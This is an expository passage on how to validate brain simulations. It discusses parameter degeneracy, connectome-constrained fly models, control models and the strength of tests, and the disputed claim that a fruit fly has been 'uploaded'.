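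The authors replied that they had to get the columns right before a larger model could work, and that their main aim was to give other researchers a well-described resource. The full model showed things that a column cannot. Separate areas became active independently, and a simulated touch in the forelimb region set off responses in distant areas. In the main distant area, the response stayed within layer 6. When a reviewer asked whether this happens in animals, the authors said they knew of no data, so the findings that need the large model are among the hardest to check. After the revision, the reviewer wrote that the limitations mostly remained but were much better acknowledged, and called the work a step forward.

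At the request of a reviewer of the anatomy, Reimann and colleagues compared how often pairs of neurons connect in the model with measurements from many laboratories. The reviewer found that the model and the measurements disagreed in about half of the cases, and called this concerning because so many other studies build on the wiring. The model nevertheless matched recorded firing rates and most of the timing of whisker responses. Either these results depend little on the details of the wiring, or the adjustable inputs made up for the errors.

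One of the team's own experiments shows that adjusting the outside input can give networks with different wiring the same average firing rates. Isbister and colleagues built a second version of the seven columns in which inhibitory cells choose their partners according to rules found in electron microscope images of mouse cortex. They refitted the synapses to keep the responses between pairs of cells the same, then refitted the outside input. The new network needed more input to its inhibitory cells but reached the same target firing rates. Producing the same behaviour through different mechanisms is called degeneracy. With the new wiring, however, the response to a touch was stronger in layers 2 and 3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and later in every layer. Recordings of those responses could therefore help to decide between the two wirings, which average firing rates cannot do.

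## Why many different models fit the same data

*Degeneracy* can arise from different wiring, as in the two Blue Brain networks, or from different parameter settings. It limits what a modeller can conclude from a good fit. If a thousand different models match the data equally well, the match gives no reason to prefer any one of them, and they may predict different results for the experiment the modeller wants to simulate.

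A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Suppose one neuron contacts another at n places, and each contact changes the second neuron's voltage by q millivolts. If the contributions simply add up, the total response is V = n × q. A researcher measures V and gets exactly 1.2 millivolts. Many models fit this measurement perfectly, including these three:

| Contacts (n) | Effect of each (q, mV) | Response (mV) | Response after cutting two contacts (mV) | Response after a drug halves q (mV) |
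|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

More measurements of V will not help, however precise, because V depends only on the product. If the real neuron has 12 contacts and the model has 4, the fit is perfect although both parameters are wrong by a factor of three. Cutting two contacts exposes the error, since the model predicts 0.6 millivolts and the real response is 1.0. The drug would not expose it, so a modeller who only wants to predict the drug's effect can ignore the ambiguity.

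### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Lobsters and crabs have a small cluster of nerve cells, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the muscles of the stomach. In one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, a pacemaker group fires a burst of spikes, then a cell called LP fires, then a group called PY, and the cycle repeats. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the parts of the circuit must be set to produce this rhythm.

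They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, all inhibitory. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, ranging from 0 nanosiemens (no synapse) to 100 (enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed). They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

About 4 million circuits, or 20 percent, fired in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, using 15 timing measures from recordings of 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if every measure lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. The length of a cycle, for example, had to be between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the original set.

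The surviving circuits differed widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100. Even among the 633 circuits that met a much narrower criterion, matching one chosen circuit to within 10 percent on all 15 measures, most synapses still covered the full range.

Only 0.1 percent of the circuits that matched the rhythm had a synapse from LP to PY stronger than 3 nanosiemens, and this synapse is also weak in real animals. The pacemaker's own rhythm largely set the length of the cycle. A match to the rhythm is thus good evidence about this synapse and the pacemaker, but almost no evidence about the strength of any other single synapse. Testing the circuits under more conditions might rule out more of them. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change the rhythm in living animals, and Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer circuits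 would respond properly to all of these chemicals.

Prinz and colleagues also argued that real animals may differ from one another as widely as their model circuits did. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined this conclusion in light of their own experiments and models, and discussed whether a database of simulations is an adequate way to reach it. But even if every lobster had identical synapses, a modeller who knew only the rhythm could not work out how strong those synapses were.

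### Averages that match no real cell

Because measurements differ from animal to animal, modellers often use the average. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed how this can go wrong in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They first measured three potassium conductances in the same identified crab neuron across 22 preparations, and each varied three- to fourfold.

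They then built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired bursts containing a single spike. The team treated the 164 as if they were recordings of one cell type in different animals and averaged their conductances. The neuron they built from the averages fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

A second spike needs enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to reset the voltage after the first, so a neuron fires only one spike if either current is weak. On a plot of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis, and their average falls between the arms. One of the team's one-spike neurons has a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another has 50 and 100. Halfway between them, at 225 and 60, neither conductance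 is low. A model neuron with almost exactly those values, though its other settings were different, fired more than one spike per burst.

Staying close to the average does not solve the problem. The team drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of it, and only 28 percent fired single spikes. Averaging did give the right number of spikes for neurons with two or more spikes per burst. The safest remedy is to measure several conductances in the same cell. Separate measurements can show that each conductance tends to be low, but not that a cell with a high value of one has a low value of the other. Golowasch and colleagues suggest that some of the tuning modellers do to make a model behave realistically may correct for averaging rather than measurement errors, in which case the need for tuning is not evidence that the original data were bad.

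### Stiff and sloppy directions

In the two-neuron example, the data do not constrain one combination of parameters at all. More often, the data constrain every combination, but some far more tightly than others. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) measured this difference in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* using the curvature of the fitting error. The fitting error is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the data.

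The example shows how the calculation works. Let x = ln n and y = ln q, so that equal steps mean equal percentage changes, and let c be the logarithm of the measured response. The fitting error is then

E = ½(x + y − c)².

Raising both n and q by 10 percent increases the error, but multiplying n by 1.1 and dividing q by 1.1 leaves it at zero. The error therefore forms a valley with steep sides and a perfectly flat floor. A second measurement, which depends on the ratio n/q but is a thousand times noisier, adds the term ½ε²(x − y − d)² to the error, where d is the measured value and ε is 0.001. This makes the valley floor curve up very slightly.

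The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. Here they are 2 across the valley and 2ε², or 0.000002, along it. In each direction, the range of values that fit about equally well is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, so it is a thousand times wider along the valley than across it. Gutenkunst and colleagues call the narrow directions stiff and the wide ones sloppy.

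"Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models" reports the curvatures for 17 published models of biological processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. All 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the largest curvature was more than a million times the smallest. The values were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant parameter combinations. Most of the combinations also mixed many parameters, so a modeller could not simplify such a model just by deleting a few parameters.

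Even a large amount of data of the same kind leaves many parameters uncertain. Gutenkunst and colleagues considered an ideal case with exactly correct equations and 100 data points per parameter, all accurate to 10 percent. In most of the models they studied, many parameters would still have a 95 percent confidence interval whose upper end was more than double its lower end.

A model can make precise predictions even when its individual parameters are poorly known. Some of the same researchers had earlier modeled how cells respond to growth factors, fitting 48 parameters to 68 data points. The confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model predicted the effects of new interventions with useful precision, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. The fit had constrained the stiff combinations of parameters, and the predictions depended little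 on the sloppy ones.

When each parameter is measured separately, the errors do not line up with the valley of parameter combinations that fit the data. Some of them fall in stiff directions, where a small error changes the output a great deal. Gutenkunst and colleagues confirmed in the growth-factor model that such measurements must be both very precise and complete to give tight predictions. This is a problem for the Blue Brain rule of fixing each parameter at its own level, because most of that model's connection types have never been measured.

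A modeller can test whether degeneracy matters for a particular use by collecting many parameter sets that fit the data and making the prediction with each. If the predictions vary widely, the fit does not support any of them. If they agree, the remaining uncertainty about the parameters matters little for that use, though every version may still share a wrong equation. Gutenkunst and colleagues deliberately did not address uncertainty about the equations.

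The parameters themselves can also have something in common across all the solutions. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, give an example with two input neurons and one output neuron, whose activity is

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of their synapses, and the maximum keeps the output from going below zero. Suppose y is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. The first observation requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The second requires only that w₁ − w₂ is zero or less, because the output is 0 for every negative total. So w₂ is at least ½ and w₁ is at most ½. The first synapse can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, but the second must exist and be excitatory. An anatomist who looked for the second synapse and found none would rule out the whole family of models.

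### Adding the wiring and a task

A *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system, can remove many of a model's free parameters. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested how much a connectome could constrain a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from electron microscope images, and used data on the transmitters and receptors that the cells produce to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits.

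The team assumed that the wiring repeats identically across the eye and that all cells of one type are alike. This left only 734 free parameters: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million.

The team set these 734 parameters by training the fly model on a task that the real circuit is thought to perform. They fed video clips to the model's light-sensitive cells and adjusted the parameters until a small second network could estimate how each part of the image was moving from the activity of the model neurons. The second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion on its own. The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real neurons. This comparison counts as validation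 because the training used no recordings of real neurons.

Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light or to darkness. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the cells providing their input are not. Some predictions were wrong. In a test with small flashes, for instance, the simulated Tm4 cells' response to light had the wrong sign.

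Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the information to see which predictions would fail.

| Information given to the model | Light or dark preference | Sensitivity to direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full connectome, trained on the task | Good | Good | Good |
| Full connectome, random parameters | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Connections between cells and their signs, but no synapse counts; trained | Good | Good | Poor |
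| Connections between cell types only; trained | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Random parameters also did well on light and dark, so the perfect score there is weaker evidence for the trained parameters than it first appears. These predictions needed the sign of each connection. Direction is a harder test, because the model passed it only with both the wiring and the training. The division into cell types also mattered. Merging them into three broad classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as poor as with random parameters, but merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and the four subtypes of T5 into another, did not make them worse.

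Even with all the constraints, the 50 models reached different solutions. In real flies, the T4 subtype T4c prefers upward motion. T4c had the same preference in one group of models, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was only 0.4 percent lower than the downward group's, which is a weak basis for choosing between them. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c, had swapped their preferences for light and dark, and this reversed T4c's preferred direction. A recording from T4c is enough to identify the correct group, in which Mi4 and Mi9 also behave correctly.

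The first draft's abstract said that measurements of connectivity alone could predict neural activity. In *Peer Review File* (2024), one referee called this incorrect because the modellers also needed to know the task and to have real recordings for choosing among the models. The published abstract describes the activity as that of "a specified neural computation". The referee also doubted that the method would work as well elsewhere, since the fly's visual system is repetitive, heavily studied, and made of neurons that mostly signal with graded voltages instead of spikes.

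A prediction about a cell that nobody has recorded would be more convincing than agreement with published results, because knowledge of the answer could not have influenced the modelling. The models make such a prediction about a cell type called TmY3, which they suggest detects motion independently of T4 and T5. No experiment had shown this when the study appeared.

### How a few recordings can help

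Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* that networks trained on the same task from different random starting points can develop qualitatively different dynamics, only some of which resemble neural data. Recording from every neuron would reduce this ambiguity but is rarely possible, so modelers need to know how many recordings are enough.

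Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. In each pair, the teacher stands for the brain, and the student has the same wiring but not the teacher's single-neuron parameters, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real fly connectomes, one from a larval circuit for movement and the other from the adult system that tracks heading.

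A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the rest well above chance. The number required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns in the activity. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is a mixture of three patterns, a few well-chosen neurons can show how strong each pattern is at any moment. The theory also indicates which neurons to record first. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

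These results depend on conditions that may not hold for real brains. The student has the teacher's exact wiring, whereas a real connectome contains errors. The teacher is also an artificial network of the same general kind as the student, whereas a real neuron may follow equations that no setting of the student's parameters can imitate. "Well above chance" is also a modest standard for a model meant to replace an experiment. The results are best read as showing how much data a modeller needs once the form of the model is right.

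Coarser facts about activity can also help narrow down the wiring. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) studied a model of the visual areas of macaque cortex. When its wiring was based on anatomical data, the excitatory cells of layers 5 and 6 were almost silent in most areas. But they calculated that raising the outside input to those cells by less than 1 percent pushed the whole network into unrealistically rapid firing, so the input is a very stiff parameter in this model. They then required that no population be silent and that the network remain stable, and calculated which connections had to change. Small changes within the uncertainty of the anatomical data were enough. The model's general level of activity is therefore a result of calibration, but the altered connections are predictions that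 anatomists can check.

### Practising on circuits with a known answer

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar could score their predictions exactly because they had built the teacher. The same approach can test any method meant to recover a circuit from data, before anyone applies it to a brain where the answer is unknown.

To find out when their method should work, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network's wiring as its connectome and trained a new network with the same wiring on the same task. When each neuron had only 10 percent of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80 percent, it fell to 0.38. This is encouraging because brains are sparsely connected. When the new network also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation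 stayed above 0.9 at every density.

A referee of the first draft questioned whether either half of this test measured the right thing, even though the correct answer was known. In a densely connected network, many neurons have nearly the same connections, so two networks could use the same mechanism with the neurons' roles exchanged. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would wrongly count this as a failure. The referee also thought the version with connection strengths showed little, because the training explicitly rewarded the new network for recovering those strengths.

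In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it started up three video games, and then treated the transistors like neurons.

The team first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the other games happened not to need in the same way, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. The team also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although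 none of the five they examined had any direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between parts of the chip found some real connections and missed others.

None of these measurements was wrong, and many resembled results from real brains. But we can't infer what a transistor does just because removing it stops a game or its activity follows the brightness. Modellers often validate brain models with this type of data, yet a model neuron may have the same tuning as a real one and play a different part in the circuit.

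The chip's wiring diagram, which is analogous to a connectome, made a perfect simulation possible because engineers know precisely how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists lack this knowledge for most neurons. Even with a perfect simulation, the methods did not lead Jonas and Kording to the explanation engineering students learn, in terms of registers, adders and instructions.

How far the failure carries over to brains is debatable. Jonas and Kording advise caution because a chip is deterministic, has one type of transistor and works on very different principles from a brain. They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. But a method could rely on something that brains have and chips lack. For example, if neighbouring neurons share a function more often than neighbouring transistors do, averaging over a region makes more sense in a brain.

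A test on artificial brain tissue avoids some of these differences. In *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, run by the non-profit foundation Carboncopies, the organisers grow virtual neurons with a simulator and generate the images that an electron microscope would produce from them. Entrants have to reconstruct the circuit and what it does, and the organisers can check the answer because they know both. The tasks start with very simplified tissue and gradually become more realistic, so that a failure can be traced to the feature that caused it.

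The scoring covers the reconstructed circuit's structure, its activity and its success at the task. All three are necessary because of degeneracy, meaning that different circuits can produce the same output. If the organisers scored only the output, an entrant given the lobster's rhythm could submit any of the 452,516 circuits that Prinz and colleagues found and get full marks even if almost every synapse were wrong.

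Carboncopies argues that success on virtual tissue gives much stronger reason to believe a reconstruction of real tissue. Success shows that the method can find the right circuit when the data contain enough information and the tissue follows the simulator's rules, but not that real tissue follows them. If the simulator leaves out electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells and are present in the fly's motion circuits, a method that ignores them could score perfectly on the virtual tissue and fail on the fly. The organisers could guard against this by adding unannounced mechanisms to some of the virtual tissue. A failure on the simple levels is easier to interpret, since a method that cannot recover a small circuit from clean, complete data is unlikely to do better with a real brain.

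## Tests that a wrong model would fail

Many of the agreements described so far, such as the effect of silencing layer 4 in the Blue Brain model, were easy to reach. A pass is good evidence only if an inadequate model would probably have failed. The *strength* of a test puts a number on this:

strength = (chance that an adequate model passes) ÷ (chance that an inadequate model passes)

The strength of a pass is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an adequate model would pass the test divided by the chance that an inadequate one would. A model is adequate if it is close enough to the target for a stated use. Multiplying the odds that the model is adequate before the test by the strength gives the odds after a pass. Suppose a modeller starts with a 0.2 chance that the model is adequate, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A pass with a strength of 9 raises the odds to 2.25, which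 is a chance of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an adequate model passes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that an inadequate model passes | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Strength | 1.06 | 9 |
| Chance that the model is adequate, before the test | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The same chance after a pass | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| The same chance after a failure | 0.14 | 0.03 |

An adequate model does equally well on both tests, so nobody can judge a test by looking only at how the favoured model performs.

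Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence. If a test checks only whether a response rises or falls, a wrong model may pass half the time, which gives the test a strength of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Four such passes have a combined strength of about 10 and raise the chance that the model is right from 0.2 to 0.72. This calculation holds only if passing one test doesn't make a wrong model more likely to pass the others. If a single flaw lets a wrong model pass all four, the four passes provide little more evidence than one.

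An adequate model should nearly always pass a test, but it is harder to find out how often inadequate models pass. Modellers can measure this by running the same test on *control models*, which are deliberately wrong or scrambled. If three of 100 controls pass, then inadequate models of that kind pass about 3 percent of the time. A brain model with all its connections cut will fail almost any test, so beating it proves very little. A good control keeps everything in the proposed model except the feature that the modeller credits for its success.

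### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly. The fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, while a display of a brain flickers beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal". Uploading means transferring a brain to a computer so faithfully that the animal in some sense continues there. Andregg reported "91% behavior accuracy" from only four ingredients: the graph of connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model of the neuron. He also said that the fly could not form long-term memories and that nobody had traced its motor neurons, because the original scan did not include the body. No scientific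 paper accompanied the claim.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the parts, nearly all of which other groups had published. The brain model came from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues' *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) and had about 140,000 neurons. The visual system was the model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and moves inside a physics simulator.

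These parts ran in a loop with steps of 15 milliseconds. The program first turned events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, so that virtual dust, for example, excited touch neurons in the antennae. It then ran the brain model and read out a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 controlled steering, oDN1 set the forward speed, and the motor neuron MN9 triggered feeding. Finally, separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, converted these signals into body movements.

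Andregg's four ingredients leave out the controllers that produced the walking. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands from the brain into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that a short script could therefore replace the whole connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would tell the fly to groom when dusty, feed when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* added that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn noisy or badly timed signals into steps, which hides the brain model's errors. If the critics are right, a script or a random signal generator would pass almost as often as an accurate brain model. The strength of the test would then be close to 1, and the video would provide almost no evidence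 about the brain model.

The 91 percent figure probably comes from Shiu and colleagues, who reported that 91 percent of 164 predictions from the brain model agreed with experiments, but that model had no body. Eon's technical description gives no accuracy figure for the fly in the video.

The company conceded much of this. In its technical description, it called the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'", because it hardly influenced behaviour, and acknowledged that the team had chosen the links between brain and body by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. It also warned against treating the results as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer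 to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg answered the criticism by saying that uploading has degrees. But as Preserving Hope points out, by that standard the brain model would already have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) was more favourable, describing the results as very preliminary but worth celebrating. Preserving Hope and Carboncopies both accept that joining the models in a working loop was useful engineering. The dispute was about what the fly's behaviour proved.

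### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who co-created the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group published a similar experiment in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). They connected a fly's body to the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a legless worm about a millimetre long.

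The worm's connectome has 302 neurons. The team set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, used the transmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and then left the network fixed. In the fly, 148 sensors measured the angles of the legs and body and how fast they were changing. The team fed random mixtures of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. An artificial network called a decoder then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs.

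The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward. They rewarded it for matching the recorded joint movements of real walking flies. The resulting model walked very realistically, with leg coordination close to that of real flies, but the team called it scientifically meaningless. A fly's brain is about 500 times larger than the worm's nervous system, and the fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has altogether.

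Brunton and colleagues explain the result by comparing it to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network turns its input into many different signals and a trained output layer combines them into something useful. On this view, a random network would do as well as the worm's wiring.

However, they did not test this explanation. *eLife* published the study with three reviews, and the first reviewer asked for the missing controls, which would replace the worm with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome, or some other simple system. An even simpler control would connect the sensors directly to the decoder, with no worm in between. The reviewer agreed with the warning about Eon's claims but thought the study lacked rigour. The published version is the unrevised preprint.

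The other two reviewers doubted that the model was meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and rhythm-generating circuits are thought to drive a fly's walking too. The worm's network may have supplied a real biological rhythm, which the decoder adapted to six legs. The third reviewer suspected that the trick would be harder with less rhythmic behaviours, such as navigating by sight.

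Even if the worm's nervous system did supply a useful rhythm, realistic walking would still be a weak test of a simulated fly brain, because a nervous system from a very different animal passed it. This one control shows that wrong models can pass, but not how often they do. Running the same training on 100 random networks would give a usable estimate of that rate.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly in that Brunton and colleagues trained a new decoder, whereas Eon chose its links by hand and used existing controllers. But in both systems, a trained component outside the connectome produces the leg movements. The first reviewer wanted the warning to cover any model with many adjustable parameters, not only models trained by reinforcement learning.

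### The fly's wiring against scrambled wiring

The controls missing from *The digital sphinx* appear in Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their model, FlyGM, also places a connectome between trained components, but the connectome is the fly's. Sensory signals enter through a trained encoder, spread along the fly's connections, and leave through a trained decoder that moves a simulated body. The team also trained a rule that updates every neuron's state and a set of numbers describing each neuron's properties. They first trained the whole system to copy an existing walking controller, then improved it by reinforcement learning.

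Three controls received the same training as FlyGM. The first was a rewired connectome in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had random partners. The second was a fully random graph with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the real connectome. The third was a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary layered network with no connectome, which had more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. The table gives the fly's average heading error, in degrees, for straight walking and two turns.

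| Controller | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Fully random graph | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The fly's wiring did best in every condition. But the main comparison overstates its advantage in the sharpest turn, because FlyGM had synapse counts and signs while every connection in the control graphs had the same strength. In a fairer comparison, where FlyGM's connections also have equal strength, its lead over the rewired connectome falls from 5.3 degrees to about 2.6 degrees. A rewired graph that kept realistic strengths would show how much of the remaining lead comes from which neurons connect to which.

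The rewired connectome also learned to walk, with an error of about 8 degrees on a straight path. Whether a model can walk therefore doesn't distinguish the right wiring from the wrong wiring, but how precisely it turns after identical training does. The fully random graph is much easier to beat. Its error in the sharpest turn nearly matches that of another network in the study, which fell over as soon as it tried to walk.

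Jin and colleagues also report that sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity in FlyGM. They attribute these patterns to the fly's wiring because the fully random graph didn't produce them. The rewired connectome would have been a better control here too, since it might have developed similar patterns just because some neurons have many more connections than others.

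The experiment is good evidence that the fly's wiring helps a network learn this task, but much weaker evidence that the trained network works like a fly's brain. The rewiring destroyed several general features at once, including the division into left and right halves and the routes from sensory to motor neurons, and one of them may account for the advantage. FlyGM also lacks the nerve cord's roughly 15,000 neurons, so its decoder has to do their work. Jin and colleagues measured how well the controller moved, but did not test whether silencing a neuron in the model has the same effect as silencing it in a fly.

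### Same outputs or same reasons

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, which helps to explain the disagreement over these models. A *simulation*, in their narrow sense, matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal processes that cause them. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing those processes at some chosen level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, which makes it a simulation of the writer. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so many different systems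 could write the same diary, which is another case of *degeneracy*.

More pages of the same diary would not help much, because the two systems differ mainly on questions the diary doesn't cover. A walking fly presents the same problem, since many control systems can produce the same steps. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for tests that go beyond predicting activity and include the response to controlled perturbations, which are deliberate changes such as switching one type of neuron on or off.

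Carboncopies asks instead for correspondence, meaning that the neurons in a model should fire in the same patterns and sequences as those in a living fly, whether or not the simulated fly reaches its food. This is a harder test than watching behaviour, but a network could learn to copy recorded activity without reproducing its causes. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together before a motor neuron fires, but only A drives it. A model in which B drives the motor neuron would match every recording but would wrongly predict the effect of silencing A.

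The third reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how the team could have recognised a useless model if they had not built it to be useless. Perturbations also offer an answer. The sphinx cannot predict the effect of silencing a particular fly neuron, because it contains no fly neurons. A model with a fly connectome and a trained decoder can predict this, and experimenters can check the prediction even if the model's walking looks perfect.

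Zanichelli and colleagues also list the minimum properties a model needs to count as an emulation, such as accurate connectivity. Meeting this minimum does not show how accurate the model is.

### Switching fly neurons on and off

The best evidence for the brain model in Eon's demonstration comes from tests that Shiu and colleagues ran before it had a body. Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations:

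dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. The time constants T and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and no neuron fires without input. When a neuron fires, g in each of its targets rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or falls by the same amount if the neuron is inhibitory. This change per synapse is the model's only free parameter. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

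The team concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with, and MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs. This is a proper control, and it gives the test a strength of about 100 against models with shuffled connections. But with a single pass in 100 runs, the true pass rate could be as high as 5 percent, which would put the test's strength nearer 20. A tougher control would also readjust the free parameter for each shuffled network, because its value of 0.275 millivolts may be too weak to carry a signal through shuffled connections.

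#### Activating 106 types of neuron

Next, the team used the model to predict which neurons, when activated directly, would make a fly lift its proboscis. They tested 106 types of neuron, using fly lines that let them target one type at a time. They gave the targeted neurons a protein that makes a cell fire in red light, then switched on the light and watched ten flies for each type.

| | Proboscis lifted in real flies | Proboscis did not lift |
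|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of 106 types, or 95 percent, but a model that always predicted "no" would score 87 percent. Ten of its 11 positive predictions were correct, which is much better evidence, since 11 types picked at random would include only one or two of the 14 that work, on average. A harder test would be to compare the model with a simple rule, such as picking the types with the most synapses onto MN9 or its immediate partners. The result also depends on how fast the simulated neurons fire. The table is for 50 spikes a second, and at 200 the model falsely predicted lifting for five more types.

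#### Silencing neurons

The team also used the model to predict which neurons a fly needs to extend its proboscis to water, then used light to silence 11 types in real flies. Silencing reduced the response for five of the six types predicted to be necessary and for one of the five predicted to be unnecessary. Picking six of the 11 types at random would do at least this well about 7 percent of the time, so this small test provides some evidence for the model.

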